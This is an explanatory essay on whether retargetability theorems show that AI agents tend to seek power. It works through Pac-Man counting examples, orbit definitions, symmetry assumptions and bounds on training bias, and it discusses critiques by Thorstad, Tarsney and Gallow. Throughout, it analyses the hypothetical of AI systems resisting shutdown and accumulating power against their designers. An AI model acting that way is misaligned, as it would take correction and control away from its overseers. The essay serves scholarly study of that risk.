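# Do training biases and designers' choices undermine retargetability arguments for AI power-seeking?

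## What do retargetability theorems claim, and where does symmetry enter?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual wording in 2012, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell summed it up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." People who worry about advanced AI infer that if survival and control over resources help achieve most goals, a capable system whose makers have not pinned down its goals will probably resist shutdown and compete with humans for power. Retargetability theorems are attempts to define "most goals" precisely and prove the claim under that definition.

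Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's wording conflates the claim that power would raise the chance of fulfilling many goals with the claim that many agents will actually pursue power. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The theorems count complete sets of values, including scruples like these, so someone who won't rob banks is represented by a particular utility function (a table that gives each outcome a number, higher for better). The results therefore depend heavily on which utility functions are counted and how much weight each one gets.

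The obvious objection to a claim about "most goals" is that nobody builds agents with random goals. Descriptions of the theorems sometimes invite this objection. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), for example, summarises the first of them as a result about optimal behaviour for random reward functions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats randomness as a model of ignorance, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to expect it to place high value on one outcome rather than another. But the people who design and train a system are not in that position. Thorstad adds that an agent maximises the values it has, so what it would do with those values rearranged does not directly show how it will behave. The most natural defence of the theorems he can find is that a shutdown-friendly agent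 is lucky, since slightly different training could easily have given it one of the rearranged value functions instead. Whether that defence works depends on what the theorems count.

### From optimal agents to redirectable ones

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the first theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which was presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. They used the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as the environment allows.

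Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function by shuffling which states receive which rewards. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures available after a second action, then a single swap of labels turns every reward function that favours the second action into one that favours the first. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so among the shuffled versions of any reward function, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown fits this pattern because these models usually represent it as a state the agent can never leave, so shutting down leaves the agent with only one future, compared with many if it stays on.

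This covers only agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and trained systems don't act optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality. They found that the argument depends on whether changing some input can redirect the decision procedure from one kind of outcome to another, not on how well the agent serves its reward function. An agent that picks the worst outcome by its own utility function shows the same tendency as one that picks the best.

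Both papers are chapters of Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In it, he makes an explicit prediction that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This goes well beyond what either paper proves.

### Pac-Man with three endings

Both papers use the video game Pac-Man as an example, and the 2022 version is small enough to work through by hand. Pac-Man is at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish at either a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set containing only death, and B the set containing the cherry and the apple. The parameter θ is whatever someone varies to redirect the decision. Here, θ is Pac-Man's utility function, and he picks the outcome with the highest utility.

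Let the three values be 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to hand them out.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Pac-Man picks | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | B |

Two versions lead to death and four to survival, and any three different values would split the same way. This is because swapping death's value with that of either fruit turns a death-favouring row into one that leads to survival. In the first row, swapping death with cherry gives (5, 10, 0), and swapping death with apple gives (0, 5, 10). The same swaps in the second row give (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), which are the two remaining rows. Each way of preferring death therefore comes with two ways of preferring fruit, and no fruit-preferring row is counted twice.

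To turn "four of six" into "two chances in three", we have to assign a probability to each row, and the table doesn't give those probabilities.

### Orbits, "most", and n-fold retargetability

The general definitions follow the example closely. A permutation φ is a relabelling of *d* items (in Pac-Man, three outcomes), and *S_d* is the set of all such relabellings. Write φ·θ for the parameter that results when φ relabels θ, and Θ for the set of allowed parameters. The orbit of θ is the set of all its relabelled versions that are allowed:

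$$\mathrm{Orbit}_\Theta(\theta)=\{\varphi\cdot\theta : \varphi\in S_d\}\cap\Theta$$

The six rows of the table are one orbit. Next, let *p*(B | θ) be the probability that the procedure, run with parameter θ, ends in B. Turner and Tadepalli write that B beats A for "most" parameters, by a factor of *n*, when the following holds for every θ in Θ:

$$\bigl|\{\theta'\in\mathrm{Orbit}_\Theta(\theta): p(B\mid\theta')>p(A\mid\theta')\}\bigr| \;\ge\; n\,\bigl|\{\theta'\in\mathrm{Orbit}_\Theta(\theta): p(B\mid\theta')<p(A\mid\theta')\}\bigr|$$

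Inside each orbit, at least *n* times as many versions make B likelier as make A likelier. This sense of "most" is strong in that the inequality must hold in every orbit separately, even the orbit of an especially benign goal. But it is weak when *n* is 1, the only case the earlier paper defines, because "most" then just means "no fewer". Ties count for neither side. If they are counted for B, its share of each orbit is at least *n*/(*n*+1), which is a half when *n* is 1 and two thirds when *n* is 2.

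It remains to say when a procedure has this property. The simplest case is a single permutation that turns every A-favouring parameter into a B-favouring one. More generally, a procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from A to B when, for each orbit, one can pick *n* permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every parameter θ in the orbit that leads to A:

1. Each relabelled parameter φᵢ·θ leads to B.
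2. Each φᵢ·θ is an allowed parameter, a member of Θ.
3. The relabelled parameters are distinct. If *i* and *j* differ, φᵢ·θ never equals φⱼ·θ′, where θ′ is any A-parameter in the same orbit.

Theorem 3.6 of the paper states that if there is *n*-fold retargetability, the parameters for which B beats A outnumber those for which A beats B by at least *n* to one.

The proof is a piece of counting. Fix an orbit. Let *O_A* be the members that lead to A and *O_B* those that lead to B. Apply φ₁ to everything in *O_A*. By the first two conditions, all the results lie in *O_B*. A permutation can be undone, so it never merges two different parameters into one, and the relabelled copy of *O_A* has exactly as many members as *O_A* itself. Do the same with φ₂ and the rest, which gives *n* copies of *O_A*, all inside *O_B*. By the third condition no two copies overlap. Therefore

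$$|O_B| \;\ge\; |\varphi_1\cdot O_A|+\dots+|\varphi_n\cdot O_A| \;=\; n\,|O_A|$$

and that is the whole theorem. In the Pac-Man table *O_A* has two members and *n* is 2, so *O_B* must have at least four, and it has exactly four.

The factor *n* depends on the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli show why with an artificial decision rule on the same three outcomes. Three of the six parameters lead to death, and each of these can be swapped in two ways to give a parameter that leads to survival. But the six swaps give only three distinct parameters, each reached twice, so the orbit splits three to three instead of two to one. An argument that every harmless goal has many harmful variants therefore needs a check that different harmless goals don't share the same few variants.

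So the argument relies on symmetry in three places. The first condition requires that relabelling the parameter changes the behaviour in a matching way. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of its options is *n*-fold retargetable whenever B contains *n* relabelled copies of A and the relabellings leave the full set of options unchanged. For a learning algorithm, the first condition is a substantive assumption about the algorithm. The second condition requires that the relabelled goals are actually available. Finally, the definition of "most" counts every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues describe this as voting, and concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some orbit members than others.

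### Choosers that a parameter can and cannot redirect

Suppose Pac-Man ignores his utility function and picks one of the three endings at random. He then survives two thirds of the time under every parameter. No parameter makes A more likely than B, so the theorem's conditions hold trivially. The name "retargetable" fits this case slightly awkwardly, since changing the parameter doesn't change how a random chooser behaves. He usually ends up in B because there are more fruits than ghosts.

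The maximiser, covered above, is two-fold retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes whose value clears some threshold. With the threshold at 3, two of the six versions lead to certain survival and the other four give even odds of survival and death, so none favours death. The parameter doesn't have to resemble a goal. In another of their examples, it is a number from one to six, and the agent dies only on a one. Swapping one with each of the other numbers gives five relabellings, and survival outnumbers death five to one.

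A "stubborn" chooser picks death whatever the parameter. No relabelling leads it to B, so the first condition fails and the theorem does not apply. A training process would be stubborn in this sense if it produced shutdown-friendly systems no matter what its designers rewarded.

Turner and Tadepalli doubt that a useful training method would be limited to producing one kind of agent. A good reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that trains an agent by reward) is useful because it can teach many different tasks, and few people would be interested in one that could only produce room-cleaners. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will be easier to redirect, and illustrate the point with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. That is a reasonable guess, but a method could be easy to redirect between tasks and still be hard to redirect between shutdown and survival.

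### Why the larger set counts as power

So far B is only the bigger set. The step from "bigger" to "power-seeking" is easy in Pac-Man, where the cherry and the apple both require him to be alive and a dead Pac-Man can do nothing. For the general case Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on average across many reward functions:

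$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

Here *V\*_R*(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* under reward function *R*, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control which state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state scores 1/2, because the agent can only collect that state's reward. A state from which the agent can stay in the better of two states scores 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. The 2022 paper keeps this idea, counting a trained policy as power-seeking when its actions lead to states that score highly on average.

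Size and power usually, but not always, go together on this definition. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal less often (1/3 against 2/3), so the result is not a tautology.

Thorstad attacks the link from the other direction with a thought experiment in which the environment also contains Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the original theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. He argues that either this is an easy way to neutralise dangerous agents, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to begin with. The second possibility seems more realistic, and it bears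 directly on symmetry, because if an agent values a whole group of states alike, we shouldn't expect its values to be freely shuffled among them.

Power in this sense also falls well short of power over people. Thorstad notes that an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales is seeking power by this definition. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

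### The authors' own limits

Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world, and they name cases where the results are less worrying or do not apply. If the system shares human interests, its self-preservation may be welcome; for example, they would want a robot mapmaker to prevent its own deactivation. If the decision-making is not retargetable, the theorem does not cover it. If a parameter can redirect only the agent's immediate actions and not the final outcomes it brings about, they find this less worrying but also less useful in practice.

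The theorem also has technical limits. The researchers have analysed planning and reinforcement learning, and say only that the theorem might in some way extend to other kinds of machine learning. It does not assume a finite environment, but they do not see how to apply it to partially observable worlds with infinitely many states.

In the paper's terminology, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. For a trained system, then, θ is typically the reward function that the developers used in training, which need not describe what the resulting agent pursues. The authors think that different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, but they call this speculation.

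Turner and colleagues pointed out the largest gap themselves in the 2021 version of their paper. They wrote that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to incentivise power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. They added that we do have other information, because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their answer was that orbit members without bad power-seeking incentives may still be hard to specify. That may be right, but it is a claim about how training and design work, and counting permutations cannot establish it. Developers choose a reward, data and an algorithm, look at the result and try again, rather than drawing a row from the table. This leaves open what we can infer about a deliberately trained system from a count of relabelled goals.

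## Do the theorems need every goal to be equally likely?

The retargetability theorem doesn't need every goal to be equally likely. It is about how many members of each orbit favour B, and its proof doesn't assign them probabilities. But people who cite the theorem usually want to conclude that a particular system will probably seek power, which does require a probability distribution over parameters. Pac-Man's chance of survival is two in three if all six rows of his table are equally likely. If his designers wanted him to choose death and succeeded nine times out of ten, his chance of survival would be one in ten, even though the table would be the same.

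### From a count to a probability

The assumption that connects the two claims is that the distribution is permutation-invariant, meaning that it gives a parameter and all its relabelled versions the same probability. Take one orbit *O*, with *O_A* and *O_B* as before. Its members are all equally likely, so the chance that a parameter from this orbit favours B is just the fraction of members that do. By the theorem, that fraction is at least *n* times the fraction favouring A. Now average over all the orbits, weighting each one by its own probability:

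$$\Pr(\theta\text{ favours }B)=\sum_{O}\Pr(O)\,\frac{|O_B|}{|O|}\;\ge\; n\sum_{O}\Pr(O)\,\frac{|O_A|}{|O|}=n\,\Pr(\theta\text{ favours }A)$$

With infinitely many orbits the sum becomes an integral, but the argument is the same.

The weights Pr(*O*) can be anything, so the common objection that nobody draws goals from a uniform distribution is slightly misdirected. A uniform distribution is permutation-invariant, but so are many others. For example, an observer could be certain that Pac-Man's three values are 10, 5 and 0 but have no idea which ending gets which. The values could also all come from the same bell curve, or depend on one another like cards dealt from a single deck. Permutation-invariance rules out treating an outcome differently because of what it is. Anyone who thinks death is less likely than a cherry to get the top value, perhaps because they know something about the designers,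 does not have a permutation-invariant distribution.

Even with perfect symmetry, a small gap remains between being retargetable and making B likely overall. A parameter "favours" B whenever B is likelier than A, even if only by 51% to 49%. Suppose the two A-favouring rows led to certain death and the four B-favouring rows led to survival 51% of the time. The procedure would still be two-fold retargetable, but if all rows were equally likely, Pac-Man would survive only 34% of the time. The gap disappears for the maximiser, whose choices are all-or-nothing, and for any procedure where relabelling carries the probabilities over unchanged.

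### Relabelling beliefs instead of goals

The 2021 theorems cover every probability distribution over reward functions, including very lopsided ones, so they can seem to escape this problem. Turner and colleagues permute the distribution itself, which they think of as our prior beliefs about what the agent will optimise. For example, we might know the environment a system will work in without knowing the exact bonus rewards its developers added to speed up learning. The distribution can also put all its probability on one reward function, so the results still apply when we know exactly what the agent will optimise. If the environment has the right structure, at least as many permuted versions of any such distribution make B more likely to be optimal than A as make A more likely than B.

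Suppose someone thinks Pac-Man's utility function is 90% likely to rank death first and 5% likely to rank each of the two fruits first. There are three distinct ways to relabel this belief.

| Belief | Death ranked first | Cherry ranked first | Apple ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As held | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Death and cherry swapped | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Death and apple swapped | 5% | 5% | 90% |

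As the theorem requires, two of the three beliefs favour survival, each by 95% to 5%. But the person who holds the belief in the top row still expects Pac-Man to die, and may have an excellent reason, such as having watched the designers reward dying. That evidence does not support the belief in the second row, held by someone who thinks the designers were rewarding cherries.

To turn "two of three" into a forecast, we would need a probability for each row of this table. If we make the rows equally likely and average them, each ending comes first with probability one third, which is the permutation-invariant distribution again. The 2021 form is a stronger mathematical result because it shows that no starting belief has an orbit in which most versions favour A. But a forecast still needs a symmetry assumption about probabilities, now applied to beliefs about goals instead of to the goals themselves.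 An observer with evidence about a system holds the beliefs in one particular row.

Turner and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that what optimal policies tend to look like "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs", but maintain that the claim about numbers of reward functions is meaningful and true. Their measure of power also depends on prior beliefs, since it averages over a distribution of reward functions. If that distribution puts all its weight on a function that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state gets the highest possible power score.

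### Could the relabelled values easily have arisen?

Thorstad bases his objection on a small world from the 2021 paper. From the starting state, the agent can shut down permanently, enter the left room or enter the right room. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent can't leave a room after entering it. In the right room it can stay in either further state, but in the left room it can stay in only one and must leave the other each time it gets there.

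Thorstad gives the eight states the values (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1), in the order shutdown, start, the three left-hand states and the three right-hand states. An agent with these values favours shutdown. If shutdown's value is swapped with that of the last right-hand state, the values become (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3) and the agent goes right. If it is swapped with a left-hand state's value instead, they become (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1) and the agent goes left. Thorstad calls these swaps involutions because repeating one restores the original values. The eight values can be arranged in 1,680 distinct ways. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward favours entering a room in 1,210 of them and shutdown in 321, and the other 149 are ties.

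Thorstad doesn't dispute counts of this kind but calls them "motivationally inert", because the other 1,679 arrangements don't affect the agent's decision and matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

An earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), more explicitly distinguishes two ways one might try to get a prediction from "most", an internal reading and an external one. On the internal reading, "most" is supposed to predict what a fixed agent will do, given its own uncertainty about reward. Thorstad finds this puzzling, because an agent that maximises expected reward has already taken that uncertainty into account, and relabelling its beliefs gives it no new reason to do anything.

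On the external reading, "most" refers to the ways things could have gone. The designers or the environment could easily have been different enough to permute the reward, and a sophisticated agent would then have learned something like the permuted version. This makes the count of permutations relevant, but only by assuming that designers and environments have little control over which permutation results. Thorstad calls this assumption designer neutrality and says it needs an argument.

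Turner and colleagues' agent acts optimally for its reward function, and the distribution describes our uncertainty rather than the agent's, so the internal reading doesn't quite match what they meant. But the inference still fails if the uncertainty is an observer's, for the reason shown in the table of beliefs. An observer should forecast using the beliefs they hold, and relabelled versions of those beliefs are not extra evidence. The external reading is therefore the one that could support a prediction.

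Thorstad argues against it with the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone might say that with different parents, genes and upbringing, he could easily have had the reverse values. He finds this implausible, and thinks it is no accident that he isn't like that. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime ranks highest in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of the values. But this doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because the number of terrible things a person could do has very little to do with how people come to have their values.

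He concludes that the same goes for the shutdown-seeking agent, particularly if the alternatives to shutdown would gravely harm humanity. Even with moral learning and training data that were far from perfect, such an agent could reliably work out that shutting itself down is better than disempowering everyone. The existence of many worse options doesn't affect its psychology or development in a way that would push it towards them.

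This seems right as a criticism of the inference from counting. The model contains no training process, so we can't use it to judge which arrangements were close to happening. But the old lady example doesn't show that the shutdown-avoiding arrangements were far from happening, either. It is convincing because we know a lot about how people acquire a dislike of robbery, and because the swap is so large, moving each value by 101 points. In Thorstad's shutdown example, swapping 3 and 2 moves each value by only one point. It's easy to imagine a training mistake that could never turn a decent person into a mugger but could leave an agent slightly preferring some other state to being switched off.

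An orbit count treats each of the two swaps as one relabelling, but whether a relabelled goal could easily have arisen depends on how training works and how far apart the values are. Thorstad claims more confidently that a capable agent would reliably learn to prefer shutdown to disaster. This is a prediction about moral learning in machines, and in this part of the argument it rests mainly on a comparison with a well-brought-up human.

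### Models that state their probabilities

Tarsney avoids the jump from counting to probability by building probabilities into his definitions. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utility function comes from an unknown distribution, which Tarsney assumes is permutation-invariant (his word is "symmetric"). He also assumes that the distribution gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small the region, but none to functions that value all outcomes equally, since an agent with such a function would have no goals. He doesn't assume that the distribution is uniform or that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

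He then compares situations by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Situation X can offer more than situation Y in four ways, which have different consequences for an agent choosing between X and Y.

| What X offers compared with Y | What the random agent does | Does the proof use symmetry? |
|---|---|---|
| All of Y's lotteries and some others | Chooses X more often than Y | No |
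| A range that extends beyond Y's lotteries in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 | No |
| A relabelled copy of all Y's lotteries and some others | Chooses X at least as often as Y | Yes |
| A range that extends beyond a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries in every direction | Chooses X more often than Y | Yes |

The first two results also hold for lopsided distributions, because an agent can't do worse by having extra lotteries to choose from. Tarsney suggests that survival often adds lotteries in this way. A dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens in the world without it, and a living agent could perhaps get the same lottery by doing nothing. If so, the case for staying alive doesn't depend on any assumption about relabelled goals.

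Pac-Man is different because death is an ending he can't reach by surviving. The first result is also less worrying than it might seem, because an agent that would be happiest with shutdown is merely indifferent to staying on and doing nothing. And Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely have this form, since nearly every option closes off something that another would leave open. When there are trade-offs, we need the relabelled comparisons that the retargetability theorems also rely on, and the proofs for those comparisons do use symmetry.

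Symmetry also doesn't guarantee that an extra option makes a choice more likely. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives the agent a single lottery, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down gives it a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the up lottery into the first down lottery, so going down offers a relabelled copy plus an extra option. But the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second to the first. These preferences are equally likely under a permutation-invariant distribution, and the extra option doesn't make going down more likely because it benefits only agents that would go down anyway.

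Sometimes symmetry alone doesn't determine which option more goals favor. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and get an equal chance of each of the other nine. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome (utility 0) and likes all the others (utility 1) gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second.

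A distribution containing only one of the two types of agent can be permutation-invariant, since each outcome can be equally likely to be the special one. (Both distributions violate Tarsney's condition about leaving nothing out, but distributions that satisfy it can come as close to them as we like.) So two observers who both treat all outcomes alike can be nearly certain of opposite choices. Tarsney uses this construction to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose unless we know something about where their goals come from.

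He thinks the results are most informative about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive under nearly any utility function, even without appealing to symmetry, unless the agent would have to sacrifice or risk a great deal to get it or already expects to do very well without it. He expects the results to be relatively uninformative about a world of many strong competitors, where grabbing power is risky and means giving up other good things.

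Tarsney also says he hasn't argued that real systems' goals are random, or close to random. Real systems might be predictably averse to seeking power, or well enough aligned that any power they gain would be benign. In his formal model, agents care only about outcomes, not about their own actions. When he considers relaxing this, he supposes that an observer with no information should think an agent no more likely to dislike power-seeking for its own sake than to like it. This is another symmetry assumption, and it would be a strange one to make about a system that developers had trained to dislike power-seeking.

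In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts from weak assumptions about what agents want but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. According to Thorstad, Gallow places three constraints on what we may assume about agents' desires and finds that few instrumental goals remain convergent. Thorstad says that if we assume little about the designers, the remaining goals are preserving options, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance, and do not include power over humans. Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with, and that wanting to keep an option available is different from wanting to make it as secure as possible.

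The disagreement is partly about what "power" means. Tarsney counts having a wider range of lotteries as power. Gallow warns that some definitions make it true by definition that power is useful, which makes the result easy to prove but uninteresting. Their views on keeping options open are fairly close. Neither predicts from weak assumptions about desires that an actual system will try to take control from people.

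### Where the symmetry can fail

A real system can fail to meet the theorem's conditions, either because some relabelled parameters aren't allowed or because training doesn't respond to relabelling in a matching way. Unequal probabilities undermine only the forecast based on the theorem, which remains true.

The simplest version of retargetability in Turner and Tadepalli assumes that every relabelling of an allowed parameter is also allowed, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this ignores which parameters are plausible. Their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts in one room of a temple, shows how much the result can depend on this assumption. Suppose a reward function can assign any number to any final screen, and a perfect planner maximises reward. Far more screens are reachable by leaving the first room than by staying in it, and the guaranteed ratio of reward functions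 that make the planner leave to those that make it stay is roughly the ratio between those two numbers of screens.

Suppose instead that the reward adds up fixed amounts for the items the player holds, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. With four kinds of item, there are only four numbers to rearrange. For a learning algorithm that can explore three more rooms, Turner and Tadepalli argue only that swapping the values of key and sword redirects it out of the first room. In general, one such swap guarantees that at least as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. The algorithm is also weaker here, but much of the original ratio came from reward functions that no list of item values can express.

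In the simplest failure, some rows of the Pac-Man table are much more likely than others, even though every row is available and Pac-Man responds faithfully to each. This might happen because a designer wants a particular result, or because a process produces simple goals more often than complicated ones. If twice as many rows lead to one outcome as to another, that outcome is twice as likely only if the differences in probability happen to cancel out.

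The last possibility is that training doesn't treat relabelled rewards alike. DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any of the item-based reward functions, so rewards outside that room have no effect on it. Turner and Tadepalli also imagine giving the agent a reward of 1 for being in the starting state and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. Moving that reward to the end of the game gives a relabelled version of the same reward function, but most algorithms available when they wrote in 2022 would have failed to learn to reach it.

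In this example the asymmetry favours staying put, which is the analogue of not seeking power. Turner and Tadepalli take this as a warning. They think that the agents of the time were harmless because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes, and that better exploration will remove this protection. That seems right when the asymmetry comes from poor exploration. But an algorithm can explore well and still find some goals easier to learn than their relabelled versions, and it isn't obvious that such biases will fade as algorithms improve.

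## How strong must a bias be to overturn the count?

A bias towards some goals doesn't automatically overturn the count. Survival has twice as many rows as death in Pac-Man's table, so a process that slightly favours death will still usually produce a Pac-Man that survives. The amount of bias needed to overturn the conclusion depends on *n*, the number of B-choosing versions of each A-choosing parameter.

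### A bound from the counting proof

In the proof of Theorem 3.6, Turner and Tadepalli turn each A-choosing parameter into *n* distinct B-choosing ones. The bound below is a short calculation from that proof, not a published result. Give every parameter θ a probability P(θ), and let P(A) and P(B) be the total probabilities of the parameters that choose A and of those that choose B. Suppose no A-choosing parameter is more than *k* times as likely as any of its *n* permuted versions. Then for every A-choosing θ and every *i* from 1 to *n*,

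$$P(\theta)\le k\,P(\varphi_i\cdot\theta)$$

Add up these *n* inequalities, and then add up the results for all the A-choosing parameters:

$$n\,P(A)\;\le\; k\sum_{\theta\text{ chooses }A}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\varphi_i\cdot\theta)\;\le\;k\,P(B)$$

The second step works because, as in the original proof, the permuted versions are distinct and all choose B. Dividing by *k* gives

$$P(B)\;\ge\;\frac{n}{k}\,P(A)$$

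Here *k* is the weight ratio, and when it is 1, the bound reduces to the permutation-invariant result. B is still more likely than A as long as *k* is below *n*. Since P(A) and P(B) can't add up to more than 1, the bound also means that P(A) is at most *k*/(*n*+*k*).

In Pac-Man, *n* is 2. If each of the two death rows is *k* times as likely as each of the four survival rows, the chance of death is 2*k*/(2*k*+4), or *k*/(*k*+2).

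| Weight ratio *k* | Chance of death |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 5/6 |
| 18 | 9/10 |

So designers who want Pac-Man to die, and who succeed nine times out of ten, have produced a weight ratio of 18.

When *k* is greater than *n*, we can't infer from the bound which outcome is more likely, so we can't conclude that A is. Suppose the designers don't care whether Pac-Man lives but like cherries, so that each row in which the cherry is worth more than the apple is ten times as likely as each row in which it's worth less. The death row (10, 5, 0) is then ten times as likely as one of its survival versions, (0, 5, 10), and *k* is 10. The bound guarantees only that the chance of death is at most 5/6. But the death rows have a total weight of 11 and the survival rows 22, so the actual chance of death is 1/3, the same as without the bias.

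We can tighten the bound by comparing the probability of each A-choosing parameter with the average probability of its *n* versions, because the derivation uses only the sum of those probabilities. In the cherry example, the largest such ratio is 10 to 5.5, or about 1.8. This is less than 2, so survival is more likely. Averaging also covers relabelled goals that are formally allowed but never occur in practice. These have probability zero and lower the average.

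For A to be likelier than B, then, *k* must exceed *n*, but this isn't sufficient, because B may also contain parameters that aren't permuted versions of anything in A, and these add to P(B). Someone who only wants to block the inference to power-seeking needs to show that *k* could plausibly be larger than *n*. To predict shutdown, they would also need an upper limit on the total probability of B.

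### Measuring a bias in bits

Bias is easier to measure in bits when *n* is large. One bit of selection is a choice between two equally likely halves of the possibilities. If a process makes A-choosing parameters *k* times as likely as their B-choosing versions, it supplies log₂ *k* bits in favour of A.

Only information that distinguishes A from B counts towards this total. If we learn for certain that Pac-Man prefers cherries to apples, we can cross out three of his six rows, which is a full bit of information. But one death row and two survival rows remain, so his chance of dying is still one in three. Learning which three values are assigned to the outcomes doesn't change his chance either, however many bits it takes, because four of the six ways to assign any three different values favour survival. So a developer can learn a lot about a system's goals without learning anything about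 whether it favours shutdown.

The next table shows how many bits are needed in the best case for A. In that case, every A-choosing parameter is exactly *k* times as likely as each of its versions, and B contains only those versions, so the odds of A against B are *k* to *n*.

| *n* | Bits for even odds | Bits for 99% confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Pac-Man) | 1 | 7.6 |
| One million | 19.9 | 26.6 |
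| 10¹⁸² | 604.6 | 611.2 |

With *n* at one million, 99% confidence in A requires a weight ratio of about 99 million, or about 27 bits. Most of those bits offset the count, and fewer than seven are needed to get from even odds to 99%. A test that passes every A-choosing parameter and rejects 999 out of every 1,000 B-choosing ones supplies about ten bits. Three such tests would be enough if they were independent, but a second test that misses the same B-choosing parameters as the first adds nothing.

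The figure of 10¹⁸² comes from a toy example of Turner's. An agent watches a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 steps and can flip one pixel per step. One opening move leaves it able to flip only the first two pixels from then on, and another leaves all 10,000 available. There are 2⁴⁹ possible histories (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴) after the restrictive move and 10¹⁹⁶ after the other. Turner concludes that for every utility function over histories, the permuted versions that favour the freer move outnumber the rest by at least 10¹⁸² to one. (Dividing exactly gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹, which is three bits less.)

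Overcoming a ratio of 10¹⁸² takes about 605 bits of information, roughly the storage used by 76 characters of plain text. Training data contains far more than that, but most of it may not help distinguish goals that favour keeping options open from goals that don't. We can therefore conclude little from the amount of data alone about whether training overcomes the ratio.

As in Montezuma's Revenge, the number depends heavily on what kinds of goals we count. A smaller version of the pixel example has four pixels, and one opening move kills the agent. If goals are about whole histories, the agent has 4⁴⁹ times as many histories available if it survives as if it dies, and it takes 98 bits to make up the difference. If goals are only about the final picture, the agent can reach 16 pictures if it survives and one if it dies, a difference of four bits. If utility can depend on both what the agent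 sees and what it does at every step, Turner finds that neither opening move has an advantage, so *n* is 1.

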